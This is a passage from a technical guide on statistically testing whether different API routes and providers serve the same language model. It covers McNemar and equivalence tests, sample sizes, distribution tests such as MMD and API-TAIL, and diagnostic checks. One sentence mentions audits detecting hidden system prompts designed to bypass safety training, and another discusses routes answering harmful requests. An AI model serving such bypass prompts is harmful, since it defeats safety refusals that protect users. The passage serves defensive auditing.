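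More generally, if *b* prompts vary only on the first route and *c* only on the second, the p-value is

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

with a maximum of 1. For the cited passages, the reported p-value of 0.006 corresponds to 11 discordant prompts in one direction and 1 in the other:

$$p = 2 \times \frac{1 + 12}{2^{12}} = 0.0063$$

The exact test can't give a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold with fewer than six discordant prompts, even if they all differ in the same direction. Suzuki's label test for Haiku 4.5 had only four, so it could not have reached significance.

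*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends a less conservative version called the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed result from the two-sided p-value.

| Discordant prompts, all in one direction | Exact p-value | Mid-p value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.031 | 0.016 |

In calculations covering 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, the average false alarm rate at the 5% threshold was 2.0% for the exact test and 3.5% for the mid-p test. The mid-p test's rate never exceeded 5%, so it can find more real differences while keeping false alarms within that limit. Evaluators still have to choose it in advance, because with five discordant prompts a result can be significant under one test but not the other.

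A one-sided test also halves the p-value. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses one because it tests only whether a change made a model less accurate. Such a test suits an evaluator who decided beforehand to check whether a cloud route is worse than the developer's API, but not one who would report a difference in either direction.

The McNemar test is uninformative when every prompt has the same result on both routes. Opus 5.5's full output varied on all 70 prompts through both routes, so there were no discordant prompts and the p-value was 1. It would still have been 1 if one route's answers had varied by only a word and the other's had been completely rewritten. Tests that compare whole output distributions can detect differences that don't appear in these counts.

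### What no detected difference leaves open

Haiku 4.5's label didn't vary on any of the 70 prompts through Bedrock. But up to 4.2% of such prompts, or 42 in a set of 1,000, could still have variable labels, because at that rate the chance of seeing none in 70 prompts is (1 − 0.042)⁷⁰, or about 5%. This limit is a little optimistic because Suzuki used some combinations of device and requirement at more than one length, so the 70 prompts came from only 49 combinations. If prompts from the same combination always behaved alike, the test would have 49 independent cases, and the limit would be 5.9%. The limit is also optimistic because a variable label can look stable in five runs.

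A p-value above 0.05 is weak evidence that two routes behave alike, because a small enough test will almost never find a difference even when one exists. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 1,707 published comparisons between a model and a compressed version of it. In about 71% of them, the data could show neither a difference nor equivalence within two percentage points.

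In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the two models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they answered different sets of questions correctly. Across all the comparisons, the median share of questions whose result changed was about five times the median change in accuracy. Someone who relies on individual answers should therefore set a limit on that share as well as on the difference in scores.

### Testing for equivalence

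An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the routes differ by at least the margin, and the evaluator needs enough evidence to reject it. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST), which *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits to Schuirmann and Westlake. To show equivalence within a margin of 3 points, one test must rule out that the cloud route scores at least 3 points lower, and the other must rule out that it scores at least 3 points higher.

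A simpler way to get the same answer is to check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* explains that this happens exactly when both tests succeed at the 5% level. The interval is 90% because each test leaves 5% at one end.

For *N* matched prompts with *b* and *c* discordant prompts in the two directions, the estimated difference and its standard error are

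$$\hat d = \frac{b-c}{N} \qquad SE = \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/N}}{N}$$

and the 90% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors.

Opus 5.5's label varied on 12 of 70 prompts through the Claude API and 10 through Bedrock. The McNemar p-value of 0.754 implies that six prompts varied only on the Claude API, four only on Bedrock and six on both. The difference is 2.9 points, with a standard error of 4.5 points and a 90% interval from −4.6 to 10.3 points. The McNemar test found no sign of a difference, but because the interval extends past 10 points, the data can't establish equivalence even with a 10-point margin.

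Conversely, a large test can detect a difference smaller than the researchers consider important. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models' scores on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles. On 900 matched puzzles per model, McNemar tests found a difference for four models, of at most 4.8 points. But all 12 models that scored well enough for the analysis, including those four, passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin.

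The result therefore depends heavily on the margin. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested a system on 635 rules with a margin fixed in advance at 5 points. The system's results were equivalent to GPT-5.2's, but equivalence to Claude Opus 4.6 held only with a margin of 7 points. The paper reports near-parity with Opus instead of widening the margin to claim equivalence. It also warns that each result came from a single run, so the intervals don't include variation between runs.

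A margin needs a reason that readers can judge. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a 5-point margin because the groups of models to be distinguished differed by 30 to 48 points. That margin makes sense for sorting models into groups, but a company that automates thousands of decisions might find a 5-point drop unacceptable. Many published claims have no margin. Singh checked 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none had a numerical margin set in advance.

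### How many prompts an equivalence test needs

The number of prompts depends on the margin *m* and the share of discordant prompts *p<sub>d</sub>*. If there is no true difference, the standard error is about √(*p<sub>d</sub>*/*N*). For a test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of establishing equivalence, the formula is

$$N = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,p_d}{m^2}$$

With 10% discordant prompts and a 3-point margin:

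$$N = \frac{2.927^2 \times 0.10}{0.03^2} \approx 950$$

The value 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test, and 1.282 comes from the power. Two identical routes fail the test if the interval extends past either end of the margin, so the 20% chance of failure is split into 10% at each end. The value 1.282 leaves 10% in one tail of a normal distribution.

Singh's formula uses 0.842 instead, which leaves 20% at each end. It gives 687 prompts for the same case, which would have only about a 60% chance of establishing equivalence. Singh's published tables give useful estimates of how often models disagree, but the sample sizes in them need to be about 39% larger for 80% power.

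The table gives approximate numbers of prompts, assuming no true difference.

| Equivalence margin | 5% discordant | 10% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4,280 | 8,560 | 17,130 |
| 2 points | 1,070 | 2,140 | 4,280 |
| 3 points | 480 | 950 | 1,900 |
| 5 points | 170 | 340 | 690 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed. A small true difference also increases the number, because it brings the interval closer to one end of the margin. With 10% discordant prompts and a 3-point margin, the requirement rises from 950 prompts with no true difference to about 1,540 with a difference of 1 point and about 6,160 with a difference of 2 points.

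Many benchmarks have too few questions to support a narrow margin. If 10% of prompts are discordant, the narrowest margin that GSM8K can support with its 1,319 questions is about 2.5 percentage points. For GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, it is about 6.6 points.

The share of discordant prompts varies widely, so the best way to estimate it is to run a pilot on both routes. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 questions. Simply rerunning the test changed whether the answer was correct on 1.3% of questions, and changing the inference engine changed it on 2.8%. Neither changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points. Answers from hosted reasoning models may differ much more often, judging by Opus 5.5's varying labels.

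Repeating each question can reduce the number of questions needed, but not necessarily the number of calls. Suppose 20% of questions are coin tosses on both routes and the rest always give the same result. With one run per route, the routes disagree on 10% of questions, so the test needs 950 questions and 1,900 calls. If the evaluator runs each question five times per route and averages the results, the variance falls to a fifth, and the test needs 190 questions but still 1,900 calls. This is the best case for repeats because all the disagreement is random, and averaging can't remove a stable difference between the routes. Repeats are therefore most useful when the benchmark has no more questions to add.

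Evaluators who only want to detect a difference can save money by removing prompts whose results never change. Kübler and colleagues ran one benchmark ten times at a temperature of 0.3 and dropped the questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. This almost halved the test but kept 89% of the questions whose result changed when they stored part of the model's working memory with fewer bits. For an equivalence test, the evaluator would have to widen the margin, because a 3-point difference on the full benchmark becomes about 6 points if all the changes are in the half that remains.

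### Many models and metrics

Suzuki's first-day route comparison involves 42 tests, covering six parts of each answer for seven models. Even if no routes differed, about two of the 42 p-values could fall below 0.05 by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/42, or about 0.0012.

Haiku 4.5's difference in full output easily passes this stricter threshold (p < 0.000001), but its difference in cited passages (p = 0.006) does not. If Suzuki had named cited passages in advance as the only outcome, the threshold for the seven remaining tests would have been 0.0071, and the difference would have passed. Choosing one main outcome in advance can therefore make a test more sensitive without more data.

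The sample size calculation should also account for the correction. For example, *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* compares four models in six pairs and uses a significance threshold of 0.05/6 to calculate its sample size.

The Bonferroni correction becomes very strict in large surveys. Evaluators can instead control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results they flag. *Forty Questions* (2026) limited this rate to 5% and flagged 22 of 96 endpoints as different from other providers of the same model. About one of the 22 could be a false alarm, which is acceptable if someone will investigate each flagged endpoint.

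Equivalence tests need no threshold correction when an evaluator wants to claim that all seven models behave alike on both routes, because that claim already requires all seven tests to succeed. But if each test has 80% power and the results are independent, all seven succeed only 21% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 1,600 prompts per model instead of 950. An evaluator who instead plans to report whichever models pass should correct the threshold, as *NOLLI* does for its 12 models.

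Combining several benchmarks into one test avoids some of these corrections but can hide a drop on a single benchmark. Kübler and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that has 8-bit weights. A test on all the questions together found no significant drop in accuracy (p = 0.21), but a test for the largest drop on any one benchmark, corrected for the search across benchmarks, did (p = 0.014). They suggest running both, along with a third test that combines the benchmarks' separate p-values. If each test uses a 5% threshold and any of the three can raise an alarm, the overall false alarm rate could be as high as 15%, so an evaluator who needs 5% overall should use a stricter threshold for each.

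### Safety behaviour and rare failures

A general benchmark's total score can hide a serious difference in safety behaviour. Suppose 20 of its 1,000 prompts are harmful requests, and the model refuses all 20 through the developer's API but answers 10 of them through the cloud route. If everything else is the same, the total scores differ by one point, well inside a 3-point margin, while the refusal rates on the harmful requests differ by 50 percentage points.

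Safety tests need their own prompts and separate scores for harmful and harmless requests. If a filter on one route blocks five more harmful requests but also five more harmless ones, a combined score won't change. The equivalence margins can also differ by direction. An evaluator may need to rule out even a small increase in harmful answers but have no objection to a decrease. In that case, only the one-sided test that rules out an increase is necessary.

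Rare failures are hard to compare because most prompts don't trigger them. If a route fails on 1% of prompts, a test with 70 prompts has about a 50% chance of finding no failures. Even after 300 prompts without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still about 1%.

For rare events, a ratio is also more useful than a margin in percentage points. A route that fails on 3% of prompts is within 3 points of one that fails on 0.5%, but it fails six times as often. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* treats two rates as equivalent if one is between 0.80 and 1.25 times the other.

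Such a narrow ratio requires about 340 failures per route for 80% power if failures on the two routes occur on unrelated prompts. At a failure rate of 1%, that means about 34,000 prompts. Allowing one route to fail up to twice as often as the other reduces this to about 36 failures, or 3,600 prompts. Using prompts designed to provoke the failure can reduce the number further. If 20% of them cause it, fewer than 200 are enough. The result then applies only to prompts of that kind, so evaluators can't use it to estimate how often the failure would occur in ordinary use.

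## Testing whether two endpoints produce the same distribution of outputs

Two endpoints can get the same benchmark score while returning different text. A grader that extracts the final number scores "She has 18" and "Maya has 18" the same. Such differences can still matter to an evaluator who studies how a model explains or refuses, or who wants to know whether both endpoints run the same system.

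*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several models with copies that store each weight in 8 bits. Llama 3 70B averaged 88.4% on GSM8K and its 8-bit copy 87.5%, with standard deviations of 1.6 and 2.0 points across four runs, which is too close to tell the two apart. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the wording of the answers instead. Its test detected a copy of the same model in a different 8-bit number format in practically every trial.

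Two endpoints can both score poorly on a benchmark and still produce very different outputs. Gao and colleagues compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that each solved fewer than 10% of a set of programming problems. The version served by Perplexity wrote incorrect code, while the other, a 4-bit copy, wrote nonsense such as long runs of exclamation marks.

Requiring identical text is too strict, even at temperature 0. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to various providers with greedy decoding and never got exactly the text that their own copies of the models produced. A two-sample test instead checks whether two endpoints produce each possible answer with the same probability.

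### The null hypothesis

Suppose *P* and *Q* are the output distributions of two endpoints. The null hypothesis is

$$H_0:\quad P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)$$

for every prompt *x* in the chosen set and every possible answer *y*. It covers only those prompts, with the chosen sampling settings and output length. Two endpoints might match on English arithmetic but differ on Russian prose, or match for 50 tokens and then diverge. The temperature should normally be above 0, because greedy decoding reveals little about any answer except the most probable one.

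A low p-value is evidence that the distributions differ somewhere, but a high one is only weak evidence that they match, as in the comparisons of scores.

### How Model Equality Testing works

The evaluator first collects several answers to each prompt from both endpoints, then measures how similar the answers are with a function called a kernel. Gao and colleagues mainly used the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two answers have the same token:

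$$k(y,y') = \sum_i \mathbf{1}[y_i = y'_i]$$

If each word or number is one token, "She has 18" and "Maya has 18" have a similarity of 2.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of answers from the same endpoint with the similarity of answers from different endpoints. If *A* and *A′* are separate answers from one endpoint, and *B* and *B′* are separate answers from the other, then

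$$\mathrm{MMD} = \overline{k(A,A')} + \overline{k(B,B')} - 2\,\overline{k(A,B)}$$

where each bar means an average over all such pairs. If the two distributions are the same, answers from different endpoints are on average as similar as answers from one endpoint, so the true MMD is zero.

Suppose two endpoints each answer Maya's question four times. The first always writes "She has 18" and the second always writes "Maya has 18". The average similarity is 3 within each endpoint and 2 between them, so the MMD is 3 + 3 − 2 × 2 = 2.

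A permutation test shows how easily chance could produce this value. The evaluator pools the eight answers, splits them into two groups of four in every possible way, and recalculates the MMD each time. There are 70 splits:

| One group | Other group | Number of splits | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 "She" | 4 "Maya" | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 "She", 1 "Maya" | 1 "She", 3 "Maya" | 32 | 0.25 |
| 2 "She", 2 "Maya" | 2 "She", 2 "Maya" | 36 | −0.33 |

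Only 2 of the 70 splits give an MMD of at least 2, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. If the first endpoint had written "She" three times and "Maya" once, and the second the reverse, the MMD would have been 0.25. An MMD at least that large would have occurred in 34 of the 70 splits, for a p-value of 0.49. Both endpoints would score 100% on the question in either case.

In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage in one of five languages. They collected an average of 10 answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, and compared only answers to the same prompt. There are far too many ways to split this many answers to try them all, so an evaluator uses a random sample of splits. An evaluator who hosts the model can instead draw fresh pairs of samples from it to see how large the MMD gets by chance, as the researchers did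 in most of their experiments.

The test's median power was 77.4% across watermarked copies and quantised copies, which have lower numerical precision. Power varied widely between models. The test detected 8-bit weights 79% of the time for Llama 3 8B but only 8% for Llama 3.1 8B, barely above the test's false alarm rate of about 5%. For Gemma 2 9B, it detected even 4-bit weights only 12% of the time. Cai and colleagues later measured power below 20% for quantised copies of three small models, including Llama 3 8B.

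MMD with the Hamming kernel also can't detect some differences, because it depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one endpoint writes "red car" half the time and "blue van" the other half, while another writes "red van" and "blue car" equally often. The two endpoints never give the same answer, but the true MMD between them is zero.

A harmless shift in position can cause a test to flag an endpoint. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that one provider left out the space at the start of every answer. This moved every later character by one position, and the MMD test flagged the endpoint in 100% of trials. After the researchers restored the space, the rate fell to 21%.

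### The 2024 audit of Llama endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models from nine providers. They compared each endpoint's outputs with those of Meta's released weights, run at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. An endpoint failed only if its outputs differed from those of both versions. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed.

All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did several from Amazon Bedrock. Azure, Deepinfra and Together.ai passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together.ai. Each audit cost less than $1.

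The MMD also roughly measures how large a difference is. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about 0.03 from Meta's weights, similar to the distance between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Perplexity had not necessarily replaced the model, though. Its answers were unusually alike, which a lower temperature could cause. The researchers requested a temperature of 1 but could not see which temperature Perplexity applied.

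The reference copy also needs the right chat template. The standard template for Llama 3.1 included the current date, but prompt token counts showed that the providers were not using it. Gao and colleagues switched to the Llama 3 template, whose token counts matched. Otherwise, they might have flagged every provider of Llama 3.1.

The audit showed that several well-known providers served measurably different versions of the same open-weight model. Providers have had more than two years to change their software since then, so the results may not describe their current endpoints.

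### Tests that need fewer or cheaper calls

Model Equality Testing sends each prompt many times, which a provider could notice. If the provider caches answers, it might also return the same answer each time. The rank-based uniformity test from Zhu and colleagues avoids repeated prompts, but the evaluator needs the model's weights.

For each of 100 prompts, the evaluator gets one answer from the API and 100 from a local copy. The local model scores all the answers. At each token, it ranks the whole vocabulary from most to least probable, and an answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. If the API's answer scores higher than 70 of the 100 local answers, its position among them is 0.70, with ties broken at random.

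If the two models are the same, these positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how uneven they are. For *n* positions in increasing order, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, it is

$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i - \frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

With four prompts, the test statistic is 0.02 if the positions are evenly spaced at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. It rises to 0.38 if they are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, because the API's answers consistently contain tokens to which the local model assigns lower probability.

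Zhu and colleagues varied the share of the API's answers that came from an altered model from 0 to 100%, then averaged each test's power over that range. For 4-bit copies of three models, average power was 0.39 to 0.64 with the rank test and 0.21 to 0.63 with the MMD test. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit copies. Both were much better at detecting hidden system prompts designed to bypass safety training, with average power of 0.86 to 0.90 for the rank test and 0.75 to 0.82 for the MMD test.

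Log-probabilities can make a test much cheaper. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" and requested one output token with the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. They repeated this ten times per endpoint, averaged each candidate's log-probability, and calculated the mean absolute difference between the two endpoints' averages. If the averages for two candidates were −0.50 and −1.20 on one endpoint and −0.60 and −1.00 on the other, the difference would be (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15. A permutation test on this difference gives the p-value.

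Log-probability tracking distinguished 290 altered copies of five small models from the originals with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. The alterations included fine-tuning, removing weights and adding random noise. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly tests for a year would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

The main limitation is access to log-probabilities. Only 23% of responding OpenRouter endpoints returned them. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock among the providers that did not offer them.

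Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They could not confirm the causes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly.

### How hidden system prompts affect the tests

A provider can serve the right weights but add its own system prompt, which changes the answers. A test could then lead an evaluator to accuse an honest provider of replacing the model. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by adding three system prompts to five small open-weight models without changing the weights.

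| System message | Model Equality Testing | Rank test | AgentProv |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 flagged | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Customer service instructions, about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Total | 10 of 15 (67%) | 8 of 15 (53%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |

AgentProv compares endpoints by which tools the model chooses. Each of its 20 tasks offers several tools that do the same job, such as Gmail, Outlook and other services for sending email. The evaluator runs every task 50 times, shuffling the order of the tools. If one endpoint chooses three tools 60%, 30% and 10% of the time and another chooses them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, the squared differences add up to 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. AgentProv combines these sums across tasks and uses a permutation test that shuffles answers within each task.

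With these 1,000 calls per endpoint, AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models and never flagged a model as different from itself. Model Equality Testing did equally well in that experiment. The rank test also distinguished every pair but flagged two models as different from themselves. AgentProv's advantage is therefore its lower sensitivity to added instructions. Even so, it flagged two of six unchanged models in another test with instructions for running an agent.

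The researchers then tested nine OpenRouter endpoints. Model Equality Testing flagged eight, the rank test seven and AgentProv two. Five of the endpoints reported more prompt tokens than the official template would produce, which suggests the provider had added something to the prompt. Model Equality Testing flagged all five, but it also flagged three of the four endpoints with no extra tokens, so hidden prompts can't explain all its results.

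Three of the five had only one extra token. A single token is too short for most instructions, but it could be a duplicated start-of-text token, like the one that lowered GSM8K scores in Ollama. An evaluator would want to know about such a token even if the weights were correct.

AgentProv can also miss changes in the model itself. It accepted a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 7B, which both text tests flagged. In a test that mixed answers from GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o mini, AgentProv accepted a half-and-half mixture as GPT-4o and rejected the mixture only when GPT-4o mini supplied at least 60% of the answers.

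### Accepting a range of legitimate configurations

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that allows for differences in how honest providers serve a model. Each experiment has a list of 16 to 19 acceptable configurations, which cover different temperatures, top-p and top-k values, penalties and numerical precisions, as well as a default system prompt. The null hypothesis is that at least one of these configurations could have produced the answers. Much like an equivalence margin, the list defines which differences are acceptable.

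API-TAIL looks for individual answers that are surprising to the claimed model. A token's surprisal is its log-probability with the sign reversed. For a whole answer, the test adds up how far each token's surprisal is above or below the expected value, then divides by the standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here *s* is the surprisal of the token at position *t*, *H* is its expected value and *σ*² is its variance. In the four-token example about Maya's pencils, the expected surprisal is 1.03 and the standard deviation is 0.74. A one-token answer of "24", which has a probability of 0.05 and a surprisal of 3.00, would have a *z* of about 2.7, while "18" would have a *z* of −0.7.

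A higher temperature makes all the answers somewhat more surprising, while occasional use of another model produces a few very surprising ones. API-TAIL therefore uses the temperature that brings the sum of the answers' *z* values closest to zero. It then counts the answers that still have a *z* above 3.

To set the threshold, the evaluator simulates honest audits with every acceptable configuration. For each configuration, they find the number of surprising answers that only 5% of audits exceed, then use the largest of these numbers. In the experiment with short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 7 out of 200, so 8 surprising answers would flag the endpoint.

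Mei and colleagues tested 26 endpoints that they classified as honest from their documentation and a short test of temperature. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on every endpoint. They also simulated providers that secretly sent 10% of requests to another model. With 200 requests, API-TAIL had power of at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 experiments. Power was 1.00 when the substitute was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but only 0.33 for short answers from Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier version of the claimed model. With long answers from another deployment of that earlier version, power was at most 0.07, even with 400 requests.

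When Mei and colleagues adapted the rank test and Model Equality Testing to allow the same range of configurations, neither detected the main substitutes at 10%. This is consistent with the earlier results, because the original tests count a change in temperature as a real difference. Allowing for many temperatures requires a higher threshold, which can hide the effect of a substitute.

The results also depend on what the list includes. Without the penalties, API-TAIL flagged the endpoint run by Qwen's own developer in 27% of short-answer audits. The list included one default system prompt, but the test still flagged one provider, which openly adds its own prompt, in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer audits. Yet it almost never flagged three Qwen endpoints with 4-bit weights.

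### Which differences should count

These papers disagree about which changes make an endpoint different. Chauvin and colleagues count any systematic change, whether in the weights, the system prompt or the hardware, because it could affect reproducibility. Mei and colleagues want to know whether the provider used another model, so they accept a range of settings. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, exclude temperature changes because a provider charging by the token would not profit from them.

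The strict definition is usually better for an evaluator who wants to reproduce a score, because the served system includes hidden instructions and sampling settings, and both can change results. One configuration on API-TAIL's list has a repetition penalty of 1.1, the Ollama default that lowered GSM8K scores in Pape and colleagues' tests. An endpoint could therefore pass API-TAIL and still give a very different benchmark score.

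Wang and colleagues report a 67% false alarm rate for Model Equality Testing in a case where the weights had not changed. Accusing the provider of substituting the model would have been wrong. But a system prompt can change the output distribution, and if it did, the test correctly rejected its null hypothesis that the two distributions were the same. A difference in outputs therefore doesn't establish that the provider replaced the model.

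Strict tests can detect differences too small to matter. When Zhu and colleagues compared the same models on two types of GPU, the MMD test flagged 8% to 14% of trials and the rank test 6% to 9%, although the target for both was 5%. The evaluator should therefore first run the test on repeated answers from each endpoint alone to see how often it flags a difference.

The figures below summarise the main experiments. They are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different models and tried to detect different changes.

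| Test | Calls per endpoint | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 250 | Median power of 77% for watermarks and lower precision | 4% to 7% with identical models; 10 of 15 with added system messages |
| Rank test | 100, plus 10,000 local answers | Average power of 0.39 to 0.64 for 4-bit copies, across all rates of substitution | 6% to 9% on another GPU; 8 of 15 with added system messages |
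| Log-probability tracking | 10, with one output token each | AUROC of 0.915 for 290 small changes | Depends on the chosen threshold |
| API-TAIL | 200, plus local scoring | Power of at least 0.69 for 10% substitution in 13 of 16 experiments | At most 6.9% on each of 26 honest endpoints |
| AgentProv | 1,000 | All 630 pairs of different models | 0 of 36 with identical models; 1 of 15 with added system messages |

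### Comparing routes to a closed model

The rank test and API-TAIL need the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use them for closed models such as Claude or GPT. The other tests can use answers from the developer's own API as the reference. A cloud platform or router then passes if its answers are statistically similar to the developer's.

Wang and colleagues used AgentProv to compare nine OpenAI models through OpenAI's API and OpenRouter. It detected no difference between the two endpoints for any model, but distinguished all 36 pairs of different models. This makes it unlikely that OpenRouter was replacing one of these models with another on every request. It doesn't rule out occasional substitution or a small change in precision, since AgentProv missed both in other experiments.

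IRIS, an audit by Zhang and colleagues, needs only the text a model returns. It asks the model for random numbers or strings, which different models produce with different biases. The researchers tested IRIS on mixtures of real answers from 17 models on OpenRouter, with 30% of the answers in each mixture coming from a substitute model. With 80 calls, IRIS detected the mixtures with an average power of 0.85 and a false alarm rate of 1.7%. The average power covers 218 of the 272 possible pairs of models. The other 54 pairs were hard to distinguish, often because the models were closely related.

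IRIS also found differences in 14 of 15 comparisons between providers of the same open-weight model. The researchers attribute them to quantisation and to the use of different programs to run the model's calculations. A difference in random strings may have little effect on a benchmark, so an evaluator who finds one should also run the test on prompts from the benchmark.

Log-probability tracking works for closed models if both routes return log-probabilities in the same form. Chauvin and colleagues received log-probabilities for 5 candidate tokens from Azure and 20 from most other providers. When a candidate was missing from a response, they gave it the lowest log-probability in that response. If one route returns 5 candidates and the other 20, this rule could create a false difference, so the evaluator should keep only the top 5 from both. Both routes should also calculate log-probabilities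 at the same stage, either before or after applying temperature.

Without reference weights, a tester who finds a difference between two routes cannot tell which one changed. If the developer's API and Google Cloud give similar answers but Bedrock gives different ones, Bedrock may have changed, or the other two may have received an update that Bedrock hasn't. Even if all three match, they could all be serving a different model from the one described in the developer's safety report.

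Trusted hardware could provide stronger evidence. Cai and colleagues describe servers whose processors can certify which software and weights they are running. In a test with Llama 3 8B and 64 simultaneous requests, this protection reduced throughput by less than 3%. But the provider has to offer it, and users need a trusted hash of the correct weights to compare with the certificate.

### Choosing a test

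The choice depends on what the endpoints return and which differences the evaluator wants to detect.

| Available access | Purpose | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Reference weights, text from the API | Find any change in the outputs | Rank test, or Model Equality Testing if repeated prompts are acceptable |
| Reference weights, text from the API | Find occasional use of another model, allowing for different settings | API-TAIL |
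| Log-probabilities from both routes | Find small changes cheaply | Log-probability tracking |
| Only text from both routes | Find any change on the evaluator's own prompts | Model Equality Testing |
| Only text from both routes | Find another model, ignoring changes of temperature | IRIS |
| Tool calls from both routes | Find another model despite added instructions | AgentProv |
| One route and no trusted reference | Find changes over time | Log-probability tracking if available, otherwise Model Equality Testing on saved and new answers |

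In the last case, the evaluator can tell whether the endpoint has changed since the first test, but not whether it served the advertised model during that test.

Alternating requests between the routes matters here too, because a permutation test assumes that answers would be interchangeable if the routes were the same.

APIs often return only text, so Model Equality Testing may have to compare characters instead of tokens, which reduces its statistical power. Gao and colleagues found that collecting more answers could make up for this. They suggest 50 answers per prompt, or 1,250 calls for 25 prompts. At 2024 prices, each audit would have cost less than $5.

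## Finding the cause when two routes differ

A statistical test can show that two routes behave differently, but the cause could be anything from the grader to the weights. *Before You Continue* (2026), a test of safety awareness in conversational assistants, accessed all thirteen models through OpenRouter. It drew one answer per input and left temperature, top-p and reasoning effort at each provider's defaults. If someone repeated the test through the developers' own APIs and got different scores, the difference could come from the provider, the defaults, the date or chance. An evaluator can narrow down these causes by changing one thing at a time and measuring both routes again.

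### A sequence of checks

The first checks take the least work because they need only the saved requests and answers. A route handle (sixth row) is the label a router or platform gives to one provider or deployment so that customers can request it specifically.

| Check | What to change or compare | Sign that it contributes to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | Regrade both sets of saved answers by another method | The gap shrinks |
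| Request bytes | Compare the requests as sent, and the input token counts | The requests or counts differ |
| Truncation | Raise the output limit on both routes, and try shorter inputs | The gap shrinks, or appears only on long inputs |
| Settings | Set sampling and reasoning explicitly on both routes | The gap shrinks |
| Filters | Turn an optional filter on and off on one route | Refusals or empty answers change |
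| Route handle | Fix the provider, turn fallbacks off and compare two handles | The handles differ through the same router |
| Region | Compare two regional endpoints on the same platform | The regions differ |
| Date | Repeat the saved requests on both routes on another day | One route's results move |
| Weights | Run the released weights on the evaluator's own server | Only one route matches the local copy |

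Checking causes in this order also prevents mistakes, because an earlier cause can look like a later one. For example, a low output limit on one route can make its weights look worse. A gap can have several causes, so an evaluator should keep looking after finding one that explains only part of it.

Two identical requests can reach the model as different prompts if a router or provider adds text. The audit in *Forty Questions* looked for this by comparing how many input tokens OpenRouter billed for the same message at different providers of the same model. Of 95 endpoints, 19 had higher counts than the others. Sending several different messages can help explain the extra tokens:

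| Pattern | Likely explanation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same number on every message | Fixed text before the message | 79 extra tokens at a DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoint |
| The extra tokens disappear when the evaluator sends a system prompt | A default system prompt that the evaluator's prompt replaces | 19 extra tokens at a Kimi K2.5 endpoint, falling to 1 |
| The number varies between messages | A different tokeniser, and so perhaps a different model | 5, 3 and 3 extra tokens at a Llama 4 Maverick endpoint |

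A normal token count doesn't rule out added text. Four GPT-5 models and Muse Spark 1.3 gave the correct date when asked, although OpenRouter billed only 11 or 12 tokens for the question. The models had therefore received the date in some way that didn't increase the billed token count.

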